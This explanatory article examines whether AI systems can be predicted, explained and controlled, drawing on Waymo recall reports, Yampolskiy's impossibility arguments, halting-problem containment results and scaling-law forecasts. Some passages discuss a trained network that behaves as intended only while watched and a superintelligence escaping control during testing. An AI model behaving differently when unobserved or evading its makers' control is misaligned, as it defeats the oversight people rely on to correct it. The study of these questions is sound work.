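# Whether AI systems are predictable, explainable and controllable, and whether explaining the model matters for safety

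## What is claimed about AI, and what is the engineering reply?

One of the central disputes in AI safety is whether people can predict, explain and control AI systems. The dispute exists because today's most capable AI runs on neural networks, which learn their rules from data instead of having programmers write them. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people will never be able to fully predict, explain or control advanced AI. Others reply that an AI system is an engineered product and its makers are responsible for it. They argue that when a system fails, its makers can look for the cause, correct the fault and test the correction, as they would with a brake or an aircraft door, without first understanding everything that happens inside the network.

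### A car and a utility pole

On 21 May 2024 a driverless car of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, pulled over at low speed in an alleyway in Phoenix, Arizona, and hit a wooden utility pole. The car was empty and nobody came to harm. Waymo described the crash in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the form on which manufacturers notify defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator. It listed four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

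- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driving surface.
- The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much a collision with it would matter.
- The pole lay in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood nearby that the car would have steered around anyway.

Waymo updated the software and the map, and all 672 affected vehicles had both updates by 6 June. It entered "NR" (not reported) in the field for the cause of the defect.

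Someone who shares Yampolskiy's worries would ask why a wooden pole got a low damage score. Was it the thinness, the colour, the alley, or a likeness to something soft in the training data? They would also ask what other objects, not yet hit, get a low score for the same reason. An engineer would ask which of the four conditions Waymo could remove, whether its absence would have prevented the crash, and whether cars with the update now avoid poles in tests. Engineers call this root-cause analysis, a structured inquiry that traces a failure back to the conditions whose removal would have prevented it. The form answers much of what the engineer asks but does not explain the score. Waymo may well know more than it wrote down, but the score is hard for anyone to explain because of how such software is made.

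### What the makers choose and what they do not

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a "weight", adds up the results and passes a number on. At the start of training the weights are useless. The developers feed in an example, say a camera image that a person has labelled "pole", and a formula called the objective measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. An algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts the weight a little in the helpful direction:

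new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training a general-purpose model uses billions or trillions of examples. In later stages, developers train the model further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Retraining after a failure works the same way. Developers supply new data or new rewards, and the training process adjusts the weights without anyone editing a known mechanism.

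Developers choose the data, the objective and the network's architecture, but not the rules that result from training. Nobody at Waymo would have written "thin, brown and upright means low damage", and if such a rule existed in 2024, training had spread it across many weights. Waymo did not state on the form that the score came from a trained network, but its later accounts of its technology make that likely. OpenAI makes the general point in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

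AI models are called "black boxes" because their developers lack a way to translate all the numbers inside them into reasons for the models' outputs. The name is a little misleading, since developers can read every weight and rerun every calculation.

Interpretability is the research that looks for such translations, and OpenAI's work gives an idea of what a finished one looks like. OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few dozen connections. One task was to close a quotation in the programming language Python with the same type of mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers cut the model down to the smallest part that could still do this. In that part, two units detect a quotation mark and classify its type, and a later component copies the type from the opening mark to the end. This part could do the task alone,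 and the model failed when the part's few connections were removed, so it is a necessary and sufficient explanation of how the model closes quotation marks. OpenAI adds that these models are far smaller than frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and that large parts of even the small ones remain uninterpreted.

### The model and the system around it

Much of the disagreement depends on two words that people use loosely, *model* and *system*. The model is the trained network, meaning its weights and the function they compute. The system is the whole product: the model, the other software, the hardware, the operating rules and the people who run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and content processing, as an example of a system.

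Explanations can also be given at both levels. A model-level explanation describes how the model's internal computation produced an output, as in the quotation marks example. A system-level explanation accounts for a failure in terms of components, data, design decisions, logs and procedures, and treats the model as one part among them. Waymo's four conditions are a system-level explanation. They include the low score but don't explain how the model produced it.

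One of the lessons in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is headed "You can't build trust with a black box". Waymo's remedy is mostly to add checks around the network. A separate validation layer checks every path that the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that Waymo's main model also produces readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layout, which other software can check. This is a sound design, but some opacity remains because Waymo describes the validation layer itself as "AI-based".

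### Yampolskiy's threefold claim

Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) is the fullest statement of the pessimistic case. It has a chapter on each adjective in its title and others on related limits, such as the impossibility of verifying an AI.

"Unpredictable" is ambiguous, because one might try to predict at least three things about an AI system: a single action, an outcome or a failure rate. Predicting a single action means knowing, for example, whether a car will brake for a particular pole. People can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A club chess player facing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives an example of a failure rate. It reports that, by Waymo's own data from 170 million driverless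 miles, the company's cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Nobody can use that figure to predict at which crossing a car will fail.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions a system will take towards its goals, even for someone who knows the goals. He allows that statistical prediction can beat chance, up to a limit. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he quotes a remark on the "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. A Waymo car could therefore make a baffling swerve while the crash rate stayed steady, and neither observation would refute Yampolskiy or Waymo.

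The claim about explanation is that an AI either cannot give a true account of its decision or gives one that people are not clever enough to follow. Yampolskiy is categorical about control. He maintains in the publisher's announcement of the book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones and that no design exists that would let them. But his formal support is uneven. The table in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, lists uncontrollability as proved only "under degenerate conditions" and does not list unexplainability as proved.

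The book's title refers to AI in general, but Yampolskiy's strongest arguments and his recent statements concern superintelligence, a system more capable than people at practically everything. In an interview of 1 September 2026 for the podcast *The Great Simplification*, he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence and compared the hope of controlling one to the hope of perpetual motion. He said control would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never fails, however much the AI improves itself and whoever attacks it. He does not object to narrow tools. A tester of a flight-booking program can list the ways in which it may go wrong, such as a departure date later than the arrival date, and check each one. Nobody could write such a list for a system that invents new physics. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* (2025) makes the same distinction and states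 that people can test, monitor and switch off systems that operate in a limited sphere.

By that classification, a robotaxi is a narrow tool, or close to one, so the crash into a pole in Phoenix is poor evidence about superintelligence for either side. The two camps also hold AI to different standards. Waymo releases new software once its safety process confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some minor collisions. Yampolskiy demands no failures at all, because a superintelligence might escape while its makers are still testing it, and nobody could then try a second version. Finding and fixing faults works only if developers are still in control after a failure.

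One of his arguments, however, does apply to ordinary products now on the road, such as robotaxis. According to the publisher's announcement, he argues that people who have only a black box cannot understand the problem and so cannot make future accidents less likely. The engineering reply is that this claim is false.

### Three replies that travel together

The engineering reply usually arrives as a single retort. It contains three theses, and each needs its own evidence.

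The first thesis is that the makers of an AI system are responsible for it. Joanna Bryson, who works on the ethics and regulation of AI, said in a talk that a company should not release a product if it cannot tell whether the product's outputs are acceptable. She also said that auditors will examine the company's tests and release decisions, not the system's neurons. InfoQ covered the talk in *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*. Because the thesis is legal and moral, no discovery about neural networks could refute it by itself, and even someone convinced that AI cannot be explained or controlled can accept it.

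Another claim is that investigators can find causes at the system level. The Phoenix form is a fair example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support a broader version of this claim in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that safety depends largely on context. For example, a persuasive email about a deadline is harmless or criminal depending on the web page it links to, which is not part of the model's input. They apply this argument mainly to misuse and expect it to hold less strongly for accidents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the modest and probably correct point that some safety measures belong in the model and others outside it.

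The remaining thesis is that retraining and testing correct faults. Waymo describes a cycle in which a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the records and the company generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the retrained software in a simulator and releases it if it passes.

A person may accept one of these claims and reject another, and Waymo's later recalls show how one can be true without the other. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove on, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo knew at once what had gone wrong at system level, but still had no final remedy when it filed the report in May. Meanwhile, it narrowed the operational domain, the stated conditions in which the cars may work, to keep them off fast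 roads at risk of flooding.

In an earlier recall, by contrast, Waymo may have made a type of collision less likely before pinpointing its cause. Its cars had hit chains and gates, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) the company attributed this to how the cars detected the barriers "or" how they responded to the detection. Waymo also reported that new software had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. This claim concerns a rate and comes from the manufacturer, and the form contains no before-and-after figures.

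A correction also does not necessarily cover similar cases. In July 2026, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter freeway construction zones at speed. In August, it named police hand signals as a situation in which its newer models help the car understand the scene. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

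### Does control need prediction, and prediction explanation?

"It's all connected", Yampolskiy said of his three claims in the 2026 interview. He argued that because people do not understand how a network arrives at its decisions, they have no guarantee of what it will do, and without that guarantee they cannot control it. If each step is right, an AI system that cannot be explained cannot be predicted or controlled either. We can test each step on simpler things than AI.

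A system can be controlled without predicting every disturbance. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on when the air at its sensor falls below a set temperature and off when the air is warm enough. It does not forecast the weather or the opening of a window, but it keeps the room near 20 degrees by repeatedly measuring the error and correcting it. Control still depends on some predictions, such as that the boiler is powerful enough for the coldest night.

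The thermostat's owner, who has never opened the casing, can predict its behavior well from last winter's record. Prediction can therefore work without explanation, as long as conditions stay the same. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the heating stays off and the room goes cold. The owner could not have predicted this from last winter's record, but anyone who knew that the device measures the air at one spot on the wall could have. Waymo should ask why the damage score was low for the same reason. It can learn from tests how its cars handle poles like the ones tested, but knowing the reason for the low score might also help it predict how they will handle objects that no one has thought to test.

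A trained dog is closer to a neural network. Its owner shapes its behaviour with rewards, without knowing anything about its synapses. After enough practice, the owner can say that the dog comes when called 19 times out of 20 in the home park, but cannot predict which call it will ignore. Near a busy road, a sensible owner uses a leash instead of relying on that rate. The owner then only needs to know that the leash will hold, not where the dog will lunge. Waymo's validation layer and weather restrictions work on the same principle.

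Suppose an owner has taught a dog to leave food on the table alone. The dog may have learned to do this whether or not anyone is there, or only while someone is in the kitchen. Every training session fits both possibilities, and more sessions with the owner present will not distinguish them. A hidden camera might, and so might the equivalent of a model-level explanation for the dog, if we had one.

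A leash works because the owner is stronger than the dog and understands the clip better. Yampolskiy similarly observes that nobody has ever produced a perfectly safe human being, and that societies cope because people are roughly equal in power and a group can restrain one of its members. Controlling something without predicting each of its actions still requires a reliable prediction that the restraint will hold. A dog owner can make that prediction, but Yampolskiy contends that the makers of a superintelligence could not.

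## Can people predict what a more intelligent system will do?

Yampolskiy offers a proof that people could not consistently predict a superintelligence's actions. It takes up one short paragraph of *Unpredictability of AI*, assumes the opposite of what he wants to show and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
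3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. No person can be both as smart as the superintelligence and less smart, so the supposition is false.

Anyone who can predict a system's decisions can make the same decisions. Someone who knows that a chess program will put its knight on f5 can put a knight there too. But making the same decisions does not require equal intelligence. A student with the answer book can give the same answers as the professor who wrote it. Similarly, anyone who has a computer program and its inputs can predict the result by running a copy first, which takes a computer and some time but no great intelligence.

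*Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, gives a more careful version of the same idea. It covers only prediction "without machine aid", and only in domains too complicated for perfect play. Yampolskiy's proof needs both restrictions. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses would have no better moves than a careful child, and the child could often name them in advance. A reader comments below the article that a person could, in principle, work through a chess computer's calculations on paper. This would take so long that the objection matters little in practice, but it shows that the proof is about speed and resources as much as cleverness.

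Even with both restrictions, the proof establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It refutes the claim that a person can consistently predict a superintelligence's decisions, where "consistently" means every time. Someone who foresaw 99 of every 100 decisions would not necessarily be as smart as the superintelligence, whose advantage might lie entirely in the one they missed. The proof therefore sets no upper limit on how often a forecaster can be right. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that people's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but he does not derive this. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, he and Brcic mark the proof as not rigorous because it leaves "superhuman" undefined. They also accept that it leaves room for imperfect predictions that are good enough, and ask how much predictability would suffice.

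### Deep Blue's next move

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Its programmers could not have predicted its next move in a hard position, because then they could have played as well as it did. They could still predict that it would play to win and would probably succeed.

Vinge's principle, which generalizes the first half of this, is that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a complicated domain. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem when he proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of the editor's rejection, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

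Deep Blue's programmers were unsure of its moves but fairly sure of the result, a state of mind called "Vingean uncertainty". This is odd because people normally predict a result by predicting the steps that lead to it. Arbital has a thought experiment that illustrates the difference. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and that you, having no idea which it will choose, give each a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with the probabilities you assigned. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

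The difference shows up when a player makes a move that you thought unlikely. Deep Blue plays a move *z* only if

estimated value of *z* > estimated value of *y*, for every other legal move *y*

where the value of a move is the chance of winning after it. If *z* looked poor to you, you have probably missed something, and your prospects are worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays *z*, the dice have merely landed on a poor move, and your prospects have improved. What you know about Deep Blue therefore goes beyond any list of probabilities for its moves. You also know what the moves are for.

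In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. You can predict that you will arrive, even though you cannot predict a single turn. He writes that to predict this, you must know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city.

Deep Blue's programmers knew what its chess moves were meant to achieve because they had written the criterion it used to choose them. The developers of a trained network wrote no such criterion, and the network may behave as they intend only while it is watched, like a dog that leaves food alone only while someone is in the kitchen. If so, the developers' confidence in the outcome is misplaced, and greater intelligence makes the problem worse because the system will be better at reaching a result that nobody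 wanted.

Predicting the outcome an AI system will reach does not tell us whether it will get there safely. *Unpredictability of AI* points out that any desirable state of the world can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of them unsafe. For example, a passenger who predicts only that a car will arrive has not ruled out that it will drive along the pavement. We take for granted that a human friend would drive safely, and the rules of chess forbid most of what could go wrong in a game. An AI system acting in the world comes with neither assurance unless its developers provide it.

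People can also predict what a system will not do. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. This kind of prediction still works when the system is far more intelligent than the person, because it depends on how the program can act, not on which moves it chooses. Yampolskiy's paper reports a similar argument that we know chemistry well enough to be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

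Such exclusions are only as reliable as our knowledge of the domain. The paper contrasts chemistry with human psychology, which is complicated and partly unknown, and which people have already found ways to exploit that were often surprising. A chess program that can only output moves is easy to constrain, but the makers of a system that talks to people all day would also have to predict what those people will do.

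### Why no program can check all the others

Running a copy of a system in a sealed computer may avoid most of these difficulties, because people can watch what it does however intelligent it is. But they have to give the copy the same inputs that the original will meet, and they have to know when to stop watching, since a program that has been harmless so far may still do harm later. Computer scientists have long known that no method can determine in advance, for every program, whether it will ever do harm.

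This stems from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this. Suppose we had a checker that was always right. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker answers "stops", and stops if it answers "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

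Questions about safety run into the same obstacle. Take this short program, adapted from one published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge:

```
def program(x):
    other_program(x)
    unsafe_function()
```

The computer runs the other program first and reaches the unsafe function only if the other program stops. Anyone who could tell, for every such program, whether the unsafe function will run could also tell whether any given program halts, and Turing showed that nobody can. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved more generally that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do and some programs have it while others don't. "Ever harms a person" and "correctly recognizes prime numbers" are both such properties.

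In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this to AI. They imagine a perfect guard with two parts. Harm decides whether running a program on given data would harm people, and Control blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise. By the argument just given, nobody can write a Harm that works for every program. To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one way of harming people. Containing it would then require a guard that works for every program, so they conclude that containment is "incomputable". The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, announced the result as *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

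That headline goes well beyond the theorem. The proof relies on the system's ability to run any program, not on its intelligence, and an ordinary laptop has the same ability if we ignore its memory limits. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less acknowledge this when they remark that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people are confident for all practical purposes that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the reason would have to come from outside computability theory.

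The theorem also rules out only a guard that never allows a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A guard that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless is possible, provided that someone can define "harmless" precisely. Its only mistakes would be to block harmless programs. Such caution would make the AI less useful, and a guard that blocked nearly everything would defeat the purpose of building it. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate checks with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

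### Particular programs and trained networks

CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published within weeks, accepts the mathematics but objects to the conclusion. Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that must work for arbitrary programs, but engineers need to know only about the particular program they wrote. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

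Engineers can also write programs in ways that make them easier to check. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and CSER mentions that they have done this for an operating system. CSER answers the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program by saying that its makers could design it not to run arbitrary ones. The problems that people want solved are not arbitrary either. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people mostly do things for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle.

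This reply refutes the claim that computability theory makes safe AI impossible. It is much less reassuring about the AI that companies are building, because it relies on engineers writing a program so that it can be checked. A large trained neural network is one particular program, as CSER requires, but nobody designed it to make a proof possible. Today's coding assistants also write and run new programs as part of their normal work, so banning arbitrary subroutines would remove much of what customers pay for.

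When a program is certain to stop, the usual obstacle to predicting its behavior is the number of possible inputs. A network that classifies a single image performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so the halting problem does not arise. A tester could in principle try every possible image, but even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these, and without some knowledge of how the network works, they have to assume that it behaves similarly on the rest. CSER acknowledges that programs can be complex and have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

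### Shortcuts

*Unpredictability of AI* also appeals to computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. Some processes have a shortcut. If a coin starts on heads and somebody turns it over once a minute, we can tell that it will show heads after 100 minutes because 100 is even, without following each turn. A process is irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to carry out all of them. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) argues that most processes are irreducible because there are not enough shortcuts for all of them.

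Even very simple machines can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues cite a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It has only five internal states, but when started on a blank tape, it runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting.

Wolfram's own examples are cellular automata, in which a fixed rule determines each new row of black and white cells from the row before. Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white only if both its neighbours are black. This is the whole rule, but it produces such intricate patterns that it is a standard example of irreducibility.

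Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether such a system stays unpredictable for someone who doesn't care about every cell. Their method, as *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes it, is to blur the picture, keeping only its most relevant details, and to look for a new rule that governs the blurred version. The new rule has to pass an exact test:

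blur the start, then apply the new rule = apply the old rule, then blur the result

Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports that some irreducible automata follow rules at a coarser level that make them predictable there. Rule 110, for example, turned into a much simpler system. Physics also depends on systems happening to be predictable at a coarser level. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office. Nobody can predict the chaotic paths of its roughly 10^25 molecules beyond a few collisions, but anyone can predict that the air will not all gather in one corner.

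Even if an AI system's behavior is irreducible in its details, good forecasts of rates and broad outcomes may still be possible, and developers can measure how good they are for real systems. An insurer of robotaxis can use such a forecast without knowing which car will crash, because it pays for the total. But a coarse forecast leaves out individual actions, which matters when a single one could be catastrophic. An irreducible process can still be run in advance, though the forecast then takes as much computing as the process itself. That may be acceptable for a test in a simulator but useless for a safeguard that has to decide in milliseconds.

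Yampolskiy himself cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's result as a practical demonstration of predictability, and his conclusion in *Unpredictability of AI* is milder than his later statements. He writes that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible, "but we can still strive for Safer AI", because people can make some predictions about the AIs they design. For example, he predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals. This is a forecast of broad behaviour, and he does not claim to know any specific action in advance. The prediction is also one of his reasons for expecting a superintelligence to be dangerous. That reason holds only if the prediction is right, in which case people can foresee something important about such a system.

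## How well can developers predict the AI systems they build now?

Yampolskiy's proof rules out only perfect prediction, and only of a superintelligence. Developers constantly make forecasts about the models they train today, and we can check many of these forecasts against the results. The forecasts are very accurate for a model's average error in training and fairly accurate for its test scores. They are less accurate for single tasks and for rare harmful acts, which matter more to a safety engineer.

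### Training loss

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point in a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training process applies a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The average penalty over a large body of text is the loss.

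In 2020 and 2022, teams at OpenAI and DeepMind published "scaling laws", which describe how the loss falls as developers put more computing power into training. A simple version is

L(C) = L∞ + (C0/C)^α

- C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run.
- L(C) is the loss the model reaches with that compute.
- L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel.
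- C0 is a constant that sets the scale. It is the compute at which the rest of the loss, the reducible part, would equal 1.
- α is the exponent that sets how fast the reducible part shrinks.

Suppose that α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving it would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. The loss falls slowly but regularly, so developers can train a series of small models, fit the three constants and estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it.

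Even critics of other AI forecasts accept scaling laws for training loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) calls them "well established". In November 2026, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) had improved over time. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI also asked other companies to publish theirs and suggested using perplexity to pace AI development.

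The loss is probably so regular because it averages over an enormous number of guesses, and odd successes and failures cancel out. But the average doesn't show what the model has learned. A slightly better grasp of commas and a new ability to write malicious code could lower the loss by the same amount. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that two models with equal perplexity can have very different abilities.

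### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tried to predict benchmark scores directly from compute. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used the formula

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of answers that are right, corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, and A and α differ from one benchmark to another. If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute should raise the score to about 65%.

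They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems. These are good forecasts, although the largest model had 17 billion weights, which is small by current standards. When fitting the formula, the team also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. The formula therefore describes how a model improves at a task once it has begun to succeed, but developers can't use it to predict when that will happen.

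Lourie and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that took the usual approach of predicting scores from the loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, as models got better at predicting text, scores fell, went both up and down, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in set-up also affected the trend. On a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores improved steadily while another's went up and down, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text. The groups differed in details such as the architecture and the number of answer choices.

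The two results are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues kept the recipe constant and mostly changed the scale, whereas Lourie and colleagues compared different recipes. A developer whose next model is a larger version of the last can reasonably hope for forecasts within a few points. But developers also change the data and the later stages of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that these later stages can shift scores substantially even when the compute used in the first stage stays the same.

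### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Sudden jumps are the most worrying of these irregular patterns because a dangerous ability could be absent from every small model and present in the next large one, so developers would get no warning from experiments on small models. Researchers call such abilities "emergent". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines them in the usual way, as abilities at which models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Its examples include multi-step reasoning and specialized coding.

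In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right for the answer to count. If a model gets each step right with probability *s*, and errors at different steps are independent, it succeeds with probability *s*^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
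| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

A series of models might improve steadily from the top row to the bottom one. On a graph of whole-task success, the first few would look useless and the last few would seem to have suddenly gained a new ability. A graph of accuracy on each step would show gradual improvement.

A developer who measures success on each step can therefore see some abilities coming. Usefulness still jumps even when per-step success improves smoothly, because people who want the whole task done, or fear that it will be, care about the success rate for the whole task (the right-hand column). Small errors in the per-step forecast also compound. If a developer predicts a success rate of 0.90 per step and the system reaches 0.95, its success rate on a ten-step task is 60% instead of the predicted 35%.

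*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on multi-step questions in Korean. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 operations of training compute, then rose sharply. The researchers used the results of the other models to predict how accurate the five best would be at each step. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step but failed at the last one, a simple division. The paper suggests that mistakes had accumulated over the earlier steps. The sharp rise was therefore probably not a mysterious new ability, but the smaller models' results still predicted accuracy on the final answer poorly.

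Other evidence suggests that some jumps are real. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once the training loss falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses their result as a reply to Schaeffer's group. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. It also notes that Schaeffer's group had allowed that some jumps might be real.

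*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that used the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. With some seeds, performance rose in a straight line as models grew, and with others it jumped. The results fell into separate clusters even on continuous measures of loss. On this account, a larger model is more likely to learn a given concept, but there is no fixed size at which it will. The evidence comes from toy models and from larger ones that the researchers partly reset and retrained, because training many large models from scratch costs too much.

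How tests are scored probably explains many of the jumps in ability, but not all. Even when it does, developers get a warning only if they have already thought of the ability and broken it into steps.

### Trends across the industry

One can also ignore individual training runs and extrapolate from a series of released models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes the best-known trend of this kind. Its measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to the time people needed. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, then

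horizon after *t* days = horizon now × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, *d*. When METR (2026) added tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That change raises the implied growth over a year from about tenfold to about seventeenfold.

For any given set of tasks, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allows for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, including their failed attempts. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which might bias the trend.

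The time a task takes a human is also an inconsistent measure of how difficult it is for an AI. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

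By 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In March, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices, and reported that correcting one mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks METR then had. In November, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

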